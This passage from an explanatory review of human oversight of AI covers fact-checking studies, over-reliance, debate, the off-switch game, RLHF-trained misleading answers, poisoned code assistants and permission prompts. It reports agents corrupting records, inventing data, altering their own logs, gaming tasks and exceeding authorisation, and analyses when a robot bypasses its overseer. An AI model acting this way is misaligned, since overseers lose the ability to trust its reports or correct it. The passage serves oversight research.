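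Routing also leaves many errors uncorrected. The published percentages imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences and was confident about roughly 125 of them. In the combined system, nobody reviewed those 125, which were more than half of the AI's errors.

### Evidence without a verdict

The last row of the table depends on what the human raters saw. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of AI help with no help, each with a separate group of about 70 people. Some groups saw only search results, some also saw the quotations the AI had selected, and others saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence as well.

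Only the version that showed the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved average accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. Where the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. Where the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 61.5 per cent without help and 64.0 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

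When the AI was right, people did better if they also saw its reasoning and verdict, reaching about 85 per cent. But when the AI was wrong, they over-relied on it, accepting its output anyway, and did significantly worse than people with no help. Showing only the verdict and a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even though the scores were fairly accurate and the interface warned that the verdict could be wrong.

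A plausible explanation is that a quotation can still be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Readers who see only the quotation have to draw their own conclusion, whereas they could simply accept the AI's if it were shown.

The benefit faded as raters gained practice. In a later round, raters working without help were right 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, made them less accurate.

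Part of the improvement from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent may have come from practice rather than evidence, because the run that reached 91.3 per cent was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones. With practised raters and no AI help, the combined system later reached 90.3 per cent.

### How a good average can hide lost corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried a much wider range of tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions were factual, while others asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each question under each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer.

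Without help, people answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.3 per cent correctly. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent of all questions. Someone who always knew which answer to trust could therefore have scored 78.0 per cent.

The researchers tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet proposed up to three answers with a short reason for each, in random order and without showing its confidence. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into subtasks, filled in the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. People's overall accuracy was 61.7 per cent with the list of answers and 64.5 per cent with the subtasks, both close to the 62.5 per cent that people reached alone.

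The effect on corrections was much larger. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy was 36.7 per cent without help and 20.6 per cent with the list of answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it was 36.2 per cent without help and 21.8 per cent with the subtasks.

The average hides this because it mixes two kinds of question. Let $a$ be the share of questions the AI gets right, $q_1$ people's accuracy on those questions, and $q_0$ their accuracy on the questions it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is

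$$a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0.$$

If people follow the AI more often, $q_1$ rises and $q_0$ falls, and the total may hardly change. But when the AI's answer is available anyway, people can add correct answers only through the term $(1-a)\,q_0$. The published percentages give these approximate figures for every 1,000 questions:

| | People right, AI also right | People right, AI wrong | People right in total |
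|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| List of answers from Sonnet | 546 | 71 | 617 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 565 | 80 | 645 |

With the subtasks, people gave 20 more correct answers than without help, but they corrected about 40 per cent fewer of Gemini's errors. Always choosing the correct answer when either Sonnet or the people had it would give 78 per cent accuracy without the list of answers, and about 72 per cent with it.

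For example, in one question a user asks an AI which statistic on eating disorders applies to "my demographic", and the AI gives the one for men. The user then asks what the AI knows about their gender, and it replies that it has no information. The dataset labels the second reply deceptive because the first had assumed that the user was male. All three people who worked without help noticed the deception. Sonnet's list included the correct answer but also an argument that the AI had been truthful, and two of the three people who saw the list chose that argument.

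People who picked from Sonnet's list of answers often missed a correct one. On the deception questions, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on the list was right, they chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't simply taking the top answer. On one large set of cultural questions, people had little to do because Gemini had filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks.

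These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Some groups were also small. For example, all the unassisted judgements about the household robot came from only 11 people.

Differences between the groups of raters could explain a small change in overall accuracy, but they explain less well why both assisted groups did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. Weaker raters would probably do worse on every kind of question. We would expect the observed pattern if the assisted raters were deferring to the AI.

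Another complication is that Shi and colleagues sorted the questions by the answers the models gave on their own, not by the advice each person saw. On two factual datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people. This may partly explain why accuracy on one of those datasets was 26.3 percentage points lower with the list of answers than without help.

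### Why the two studies reached different results

Jain and colleagues found a form of AI help that worked, but Shi and colleagues did not. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rishub Jain also led the later project. They used different tasks, forms of help and raters.

The fact-checking task suited a division of labour because the evidence was often on the web and the AI tended to be unsure when it was wrong. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for models, and many of their questions could not be settled by consulting a web page. The models' confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the correct one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

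As a result, Shi and colleagues gained little from routing. They tried several routing rules on each of 260 combinations of dataset, help and confidence measure. Even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the AI.

Routing did worst on questions about safety and deception, where three routing methods all missed the same 59 per cent or so of the corrections people could have made, compared with 3 or 4 per cent on the other questions. Models can be consistently wrong about such matters. In 39 cases, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time about an unsafe task for the robot, and people were right. A system that asks people only when the AI is uncertain would not have asked them about any of these cases.

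The form of help probably explains more of the difference than the tasks do. Both methods that Shi and colleagues tested showed people the AI's own answers rather than evidence alone. The earlier study also found that people over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence. The results therefore mostly agree, but nobody has tested whether evidence without a verdict also works for judging deception or unsafe plans.

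Differences between the raters are harder to assess. Both teams recruited through Prolific, but many of the fact-checkers returned for later rounds and got better at one task. The later study covered eight datasets over about a month and did not measure the effect of practice. In the fact-checking study, the full display with confidence scores still misled experienced raters and made them less accurate.

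### AI critics

Both studies are part of research on scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, which is about how to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge well without help. An early idea was to train an AI critic to point out flaws, as OpenAI did for summaries.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to computer code with a model called CriticGPT. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises their results. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people working without help, and on code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT made fewer false reports than it did alone, but according to Jain and colleagues, their overall performance together was no better than CriticGPT's.

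Some newer work tests AI critics without a human judge. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

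Litvak did not count false alarms. If a critic lists ten problems and only two are real, a reviewer may spend an hour on the other eight or stop reading the list. So the 93 errors are an upper limit on what these systems would have helped a reader find, and the actual number could be far lower.

People and AI reviewers also tend to notice different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) sorted comments on research papers by subject. Human reviewers wrote 80 per cent of the comments about novelty and the paper as a whole, while AI systems wrote most of those about experiments, formal mathematics and surface details.

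### Debate

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Each AI has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to find them all herself.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments on debate, which had mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer difficult reading-comprehension questions. Debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

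Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of AI has the same structure, because the user has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. In one earlier experiment, human judges in consultancy made many of their errors because the AI obscured the relevant evidence.

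Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. They first asked people about their general beliefs, then arranged for about half the judges to start with a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each judge then chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

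Accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. With a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, not a significant change. In groups of judges, weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent that guessing between two statements would give. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit transferred to related questions, though accuracy there rose only from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent and the difference was not significant. A weaker AI is not a dependable replacement for the human judge. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 was somewhat less accurate after it.

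Jain and colleagues tested a one-round debate as one of nine kinds of help, and it didn't improve accuracy. People didn't over-rely on it, but they may have ignored it, since it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. They could also research the facts online, so the debate had less to add than debates did for judges who began with only their own beliefs.

### Design choices that help with honest errors

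A designer can have people form their own answer before they see the AI's. If the clinic's agent is unsure about a date, the screen could show the reviewer the original entry and a letter to the patient that spells out the month, and have her enter the date before she sees the agent's version. She might still misread the entry, but the agent's answer would not have influenced her.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar display for food scientists. The researchers first watched five people check a chatbot's answers against tables of the facts it had retrieved. Participants tended to anchor on the answer and to trust the tables too much. The new system therefore shows the evidence before the answer, and lets the user correct what the chatbot retrieved and ask it to answer again. Six people with experience in food science used it to trace problems back to particular pieces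 of evidence. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they caught more errors than they would have with an ordinary chatbot.

It did reveal that users had no way to notice that a fact was missing if they didn't already know it and the retrieved evidence didn't include it. Litvak's AI reviewers also failed to catch missing information. A list of what a complete answer should contain would help, as it would when checking an agent's log, but someone would have to write it.

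Asking several people also helps, but less than it would if they made their mistakes independently. In that case, the majority of five people who were each right 75.1 per cent of the time would be right about 90 per cent of the time. In the fact-checking study, with between five and six ratings per sentence, the majority was right only 80.6 per cent of the time, evidently because most people misjudge some sentences.

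A second AI is a weaker check on an AI's answer than a second person is. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more correlated with each other (0.60) than a model's errors typically were with people's (0.41). Someone who checks one chatbot's legal advice by asking another may get the same mistake from both.

Sending an AI's low-confidence answers to people for review is worthwhile if those answers are wrong more often than its high-confidence ones, which a company can test on questions with known answers. People should also review a random sample of the high-confidence answers. Otherwise, nobody would learn of errors like the 125 or so that the fact-checker made with high confidence.

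General warnings probably add little. Most people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues already knew that AI makes mistakes, and they disliked notices that just repeated this. They preferred reminders to check the results, and some wanted to know how to check them quickly. For the clinic, a link from each converted date to the original entry would be more useful than a warning that the agent may be wrong.

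A company choosing between designs should measure how many of the AI's mistakes people catch, separately from overall accuracy. Overall accuracy was higher with Gemini's subtasks than with no help, even though people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors with them. The company should also repeat the test after users have had some practice, because help that benefits a beginner may make an experienced reviewer worse.

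## Which safeguards still work when the AI does not cooperate

Safeguards differ in how much they depend on the model's cooperation. Showing the original entry beside each converted date helps the clinic's reviewers find dates that the agent misread by accident. It helps much less if the agent chooses which entries the reviewers see and has changed some of them on purpose.

Some safeguards display what the model supplies, such as explanations, confidence scores and clarifying questions. Others display recorded evidence or the results of tests that the model neither wrote nor ran. The rest limit what an agent can do, whatever it intends. They include software-enforced permissions, staged changes (which take effect only when somebody releases them) and undo.

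### The four clinic agents again

| What went wrong | What the agent supplies | Recorded evidence and independent tests | Limits on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood time zones | A question beforehand could prevent it | A comparison finds no difference | Undo works once somebody notices |
| Misread dates | The agent could mark ambiguous dates | A list of changed dates reveals them | Undo works once somebody notices |
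| Invented telephone numbers | The summary omits them | A comparison lists all twenty | The new system could refuse numbers missing from the old one |
| Corrupted records on purpose | The summary omits them | A comparison reveals the changes | The clinic can restore the records from its own copy |

A question is the only safeguard in the table that can prevent the time-zone mistake, since no sensible permission rule forbids copying a time unchanged. Designers therefore have good reason to keep questions and explanations in a product, even though they don't protect against a dishonest agent.

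A manager can't make an agent's answers reliable by asking it for reassurance. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking a model "Are you sure?" changed its answer in 4 to 11 per cent of cases, though the question adds no information. The paper suggests that models trained on human approval have learned to treat a challenge as a sign that they were wrong. If so, a changed answer is weak evidence of a mistake. An agent that invented telephone numbers can also keep insisting that they are real.

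A comparison program works even if the agent is dishonest, as long as the agent can't edit the program or the copies it compares. Somebody also has to decide which fields to compare.

Limits on effects need the least cooperation, but most of them allow bad edits along with good ones. An agent that moves appointments needs permission to write them, and that permission is enough to corrupt them. The clinic can still reduce the damage by having the agent work on a staged copy, 500 records at a time, and running its comparison before releasing each batch. Most bad batches then never reach the patients. A read-only copy of the old records also removes the fourth agent's reason for corrupting records, because the clinic no longer needs that agent for repairs.

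However, undo only works if someone catches the error in time. It can restore an appointment time, but it can't bring back a call the patient has already missed or a file the agent has already sent to somebody outside the clinic. Limits mainly reduce the loss from errors that nobody catches in time, so the clinic still needs evidence to catch errors early.

### When a robot would leave its off switch alone

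A stop button works without an agent's cooperation only if the agent can't disable it. Otherwise, it works only as long as the agent has a reason to leave it alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot has such a reason. The robot in its model shares the human's goal but is unsure how much she would value a particular action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

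Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching itself off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth, on average,

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2.$$

If she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The robot gains 4 points by leaving the switch alone, because she knows something it doesn't and it wants what she wants.

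Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $6 - 10e$, which falls to 2 when she errs 40 per cent of the time. At that point the robot gains nothing by asking her, and if she errs more often, it does better to bypass her.

More generally, let $p$ be the probability the robot assigns to the action being good, and suppose it is at least one half. The advantage of waiting over acting at once is

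$$10\,(1 - p - e).$$

The robot waits for the human's decision only if her error rate is lower than $1-p$, its own estimate of the chance that the action is bad. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good would bypass anyone who errs more than one time in twenty. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking a perfect judge and expects a worse result from asking a fallible one.

Sometimes an AI is right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. Their model also makes human error less harmful than a fixed error rate would, because it assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake.

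The incentive also disappears if the robot has a goal of its own. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the robot regardless of its value to her. Acting at once earns it 10, while waiting for her decision earns it 6 on average, even if she judges perfectly, because it expects her to stop the action four times in ten. Being unsure what she wants no longer gives it a reason to ask.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what a person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excessive uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from her use of the off switch. If it had another source of information, it might have less reason to wait for her decision.

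Later versions of the off-switch problem still require the robot to be uncertain about what the human values. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate what she values. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is still uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out another assumption, that the human knows what the action is worth. The clinic's manager often can't tell from a message like "ready to move the next 500 records" whether the move would help or harm her patients, so even an agent that shares her goal might learn little from her approval.

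The game shows what kind of motive would make an agent accept correction, but developers don't yet know how to give a language model that motive and verify that they succeeded. The clinic would be safer putting the switch where the agent has no access, for example by letting an administrator cancel the agent's account in the booking system.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Lang and colleagues' graphics-driver example showed in theory how training on human approval can make a model harder to check without any intent to deceive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

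The researchers used two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. They then trained both with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or a cheaper imitation of it. The question-answering model was rewarded according to a second model trained on human judgements. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with only a few simple tests.

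Wen and colleagues then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs for 250 questions from each task. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. None of them knew whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
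|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, though the answers were hardly more correct. The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests. Wrong answers about the passages came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and wrong programs became harder to read.

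Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that reads the model's internals. It had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

These results now need a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that assigned the reward never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When they repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

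Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and made a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, the opposite of the original result. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with people. The programming task had a similar but smaller problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

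The original human judgements still show how often people accept a well-argued wrong answer when they have little time, but they are poor evidence that ordinary training produces such answers at similar rates. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

Newer work measures ease of checking separately from accuracy. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, uses human judgements to sort 2,728 examples into hallucinations that people find easily and ones they tend to miss. It concludes that a model can get better at its task without its remaining errors getting easier to find. The paper also tests a training method that penalises wrong answers more heavily on questions that people check less accurately. When people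 judged outputs without knowing which model had produced them, the results suggested that this method made the remaining errors easier to verify.

Such training lets model developers help interface designers, because a user who can recognise the model's typical mistakes gets more out of the same display. But the method relies on examples of errors that people have already judged, so it doesn't directly address errors a model has chosen because people would miss them.

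### What developers notice in insecure code

Researchers can test how well people detect harmful output by giving them a tool that the researchers know is compromised. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran such a test with 30 professional software developers, 12 of them security experts. Some had a tool that writes code from a description, some had one that completes code as they type, and the rest had no AI tool. The researchers had "poisoned" both tools by manipulating the training data to make them suggest insecure code.

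The developers' three tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, retrieve student records from a database and find the internet address of a website. They didn't know the tools were compromised.

Depending on the task, 70 to 100 per cent of the programs written with the code-writing tool were insecure, and developers accepted its poisoned suggestion in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. With the completion tool, 30 to 80 per cent of programs were insecure. People also write insecure code unaided, so the tools didn't cause every flaw, but developers with the code-writing tool were more likely to include insecure code than those without a tool.

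A separate survey of 238 people, mostly computer science students, suggests why. Oh and colleagues showed them two pieces of code, each with a security flaw. More than 80 per cent said they had some security experience, but only 8.4 per cent of respondents found both flaws. Those with security experience also trusted AI-written code more, perhaps because they expected to notice any problems.

Distrust didn't seem to offer much protection. Only 12 per cent of the survey's respondents said they often trusted tools that write code from a description, compared with 51 per cent who often or always trusted completion tools. In the laboratory, the less trusted kind of tool led to more insecure code. The two studies had different participants, so this is only a hint that people don't act on their stated doubts.

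The tools of 2023 were less capable than current ones, and about ten people per group is a small sample. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study of an ordinary assistant. Forty-four professional developers each completed one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without any AI. The tasks involved setting up secure connections and letting an application read a Gmail inbox with its owner's permission.

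In a study by Mousavi and colleagues, Copilot helped participants write working code, but did not help them write significantly more secure code. The researchers had told all participants that they would evaluate the code's security, yet only two participants mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. Many believed their finished code was secure when it wasn't.

Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether AI assistants make code less secure. In a study by Perry and colleagues, summarised by Mousavi and colleagues, 47 people using an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and tended to overestimate its security. Another study found that assistants increased critical flaws by at most 10 per cent, and a third found that Copilot improved security on complex problems. The results are more consistent in showing that a developer's belief that code is secure isn't a reliable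 sign that it is, which matters more here.

These developers had every line of the code on their screens and still missed the flaws, whether or not somebody had planted them. An independent security test would probably help more here than a clearer display of the code. Oh and colleagues also list stricter code review and automated testing among the possible defences.

### What people approve when an agent asks

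With a permission prompt, software stops the agent until somebody answers. Whether this limits what the agent can do depends on the person answering, who may see hundreds of prompts in a working day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's requests to carry out an action. Most of these actions are probably safe, so a high approval rate needn't mean that users are careless. To find out whether they are, a research firm paid 1,053 testers to work on code in an artificial environment. In each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without running the command.

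The testers refused only 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Asking for permission more often can therefore make each answer less useful.

If the person in the off-switch example never blocks a good action but approves 86 per cent of bad ones, waiting for her decision is worth only about 2.5 points, compared with 2 for acting at once. Even a robot that shares her goal therefore gains little by asking her.

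By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to let certain commands run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. They may be correcting Claude's direction more than looking for danger, so this figure doesn't show that they would notice a harmful plan. But it does suggest that people pay more attention to a few decisions about the work than to a long series of technical requests.

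Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The check stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. People caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding tired human reviewers would have raised the total only to 943.

The comparison comes from the company that sells the product. The testers were working on other people's projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk. Anthropic's data from real use points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. A model did the grading, and users had chosen their own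 settings, so other differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap.

The check looks weaker on real mistakes than on the planted commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The same version blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from ordinary work, most of which were presumably harmless.

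In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Long and Chilton's travel agent made the same mistake with the user's personal card. A more capable check might still make this mistake, because users often don't make clear what they have authorised.

The check sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, which makes it less dependent on the agent. Anthropic wanted it to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". The company lists four causes of dangerous actions: excessive initiative, honest mistakes, malicious instructions hidden in something the agent reads, and a model with its own goals. In all four cases the response is to block the action, so nobody has to work out the agent's motive first.

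However, the user now relies on the checking model. If it comes from the same developer as the agent, the two may share blind spots, as even Sonnet and Gemini did despite coming from different developers. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from other files and from the network, doesn't depend on any model's judgement. But it takes more work to maintain, and it no longer isolates the agent when the task requires access to the outside.

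Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems. This is consistent with its experiment only if they review differently from the testers. For example, the clinic could ask its manager to review the comparison results and approve the release of a staged batch once, instead of approving hundreds of edits separately.

### Oversight as a target of attack

Every safeguard that involves a person gives somebody power over the AI, which an attacker may want to seize or block. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have discussed whether human oversight works but have largely neglected whether it is secure.

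They treat oversight like any other computer application, listing who exchanges what information with whom, where access rights change, and what could go wrong at each point. They then ask how an attack could undermine any of four conditions for effective oversight, which they take from Sterz and colleagues:

- Epistemic access means that overseers know enough about the system and about the consequences of stepping in.
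- Causal power means that they can actually change or stop what the AI does.
- Self-control means that they can direct their own actions, without being exhausted or under threat.
- Fitting intentions means that they want to do the job properly.

If the clinic's log contained false information, the manager would lose epistemic access, and a broken stop button would take away her causal power. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment shows that ordinary fatigue can weaken an overseer even without an attacker. A better screen can do little if someone has threatened or bribed the overseer.

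Ditz and colleagues focus mainly on criminals, hostile governments and dishonest employees, but they add that a sufficiently capable AI agent could become a threat if somebody compromised it. Their paper analyses possible weaknesses and does not measure how often anyone exploits them. But in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions, so the integrity of logs is already a practical concern.

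Many of the defences are familiar from ordinary computer security, such as encrypting communications, detecting intrusions, simulating attacks to find weaknesses and training staff. Ditz and colleagues also stress measures for the people involved. The clinic could reasonably start by storing the log and the copy of the old records where the agent has no write access, and by giving the manager a separate login for stopping the agent. A second person should also be able to stop it, in case the manager is ill or under pressure.

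## How interface research and model research could divide the work

A security engineer can keep the clinic's log out of the agent's reach. Interface researchers can study whether the manager would read the log, and model researchers can study whether the agent would try to tamper with it. Several groups have proposed that the two fields work together, though most say more about what model researchers need from the study of people than about what interface researchers need from the study of models.

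### Proposals from the model side

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made an early case that training an AI on human judgement raises questions about people's reasoning, emotions and biases that only experiments can answer. They wanted to start those experiments without waiting for better models, because most safety research at the time used simple games or simulated robots, and they thought problems on the human side might appear only in realistic settings, such as discussions of value-laden questions.

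Their solution, which Askell (2019) also presented in a talk, was to have people play the AI's part. For example, two people could argue for opposing answers while a third judged the debate. Their paper calls this a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction, in which a hidden person stands in for the computer.

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* still recommends using people in place of models that can't yet carry out an oversight method. Early trials of this kind at OpenAI, in which people debated each other, showed that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Barnes and Christiano then proposed a form of cross-examination that relies on snapshots of a debater's mental state. Human experiments can only approximate this, because researchers can't save a copy of a person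 as they can of an AI. A newer method, prover-estimator debate, comes from theoretical work on hidden flaws, and the agenda lists a trial with people as future work.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that alignment is largely a human problem because people's judgements enter at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing the finished system. They list five weak points in human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, difficulty imagining alternatives, and too little expertise to check the work.

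Jain and colleagues call the question of how AI can help human raters reason better "fundamentally" a problem of human-computer interaction. Their fact-checking results support this, since the same AI helped or misled people depending on what the screen showed. But that AI was not choosing its quotations to deceive anyone. If it had been, a better layout might have made the misleading quotations easier to read.

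Model researchers also make untested assumptions about people. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current oversight methods split a hard question into parts and rely on one person to judge each part correctly. One part might be how relevant an experiment is to whether a new agent is scheming. Experts could disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Interface researchers and psychologists could measure it.

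### Do the two vocabularies match?

Interface and model researchers can hand work to each other only if they agree on what the work is. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who study interfaces, had scored benchmarks on eight dimensions and then looked for equivalents of those dimensions in AI safety. One way to test each pairing is to imagine a model that works against its user and ask whether the two ideas still describe the same job.

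They are mostly right to pair verification support with scalable oversight. They call verification support a prerequisite because people can't supervise a system without the evidence they need to check its claims. A display that shows the clinic's manager which dates changed would also help a paid rater whose verdicts train the next model. But verification support includes stated assumptions, citations and expressions of doubt, and scalable oversight has to work even when a dishonest model supplies all of them. Mistakes also spread further in training. A manager who misjudges a report accepts one bad transfer, but raters who repeatedly make the same mistake can train a habit into a model.

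Specification handling has two counterparts in their table, outer alignment and specification gaming. Outer alignment means that the objective a model receives matches what people want. Asking the user about unstated requirements serves that aim and can stop a model from pursuing a goal it has merely assumed. But o3 gamed tasks even though it could report that its plan went against the user's intention. More questions would have given it no new information, so in this case the two fields use "specification" for different problems.

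Process steering lets a user redirect a model's work while it is under way. Process-based supervision means judging a model's steps as well as its final answer, usually to train it. Both require steps that people can follow and that actually produced the result, so research on faithful reasoning would help both. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn against treating a chain of thought as evidence that a system supports steering or verification, since a benchmark that uses one doesn't test whether users can redirect it or use it to check an answer. They also pair steering with debate, which fits less well because the judge of a debate chooses between two arguments without steering either.

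Two of the eight dimensions, retaining context over a conversation and establishing common ground, have no single counterpart in AI safety. Vishwarupe and colleagues take this as a sign that interface research adds ideas that AI safety lacks. But none of the eight measures what a model does when it believes nobody is watching. The researchers accept that a rubric drawn from safety research would have produced a different audit, and they suggest adding dimensions such as whether a model keeps to its values under pressure.

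### Four failures and two fields

The clinic's four failures give a more practical basis for dividing the work than matching terms does.

| Failure | Who can reduce it | What they need from each other | What they can hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the goal | Mainly interface researchers, through questions and editable plans | Models that notice when a request is incomplete | Records of what users left out, for use in training |
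| Honest error | Model researchers reduce the number of errors, and interface researchers help people catch them | Confidence scores that point to likely errors, and lists of the errors people miss | Error rates for each task, and catch rates for each display |
| Misreporting | Model researchers train for honesty, and interface researchers display recorded evidence | Knowledge of what models misreport, and of which false reports people believe | Misreporting rates, and detection rates under a realistic workload |
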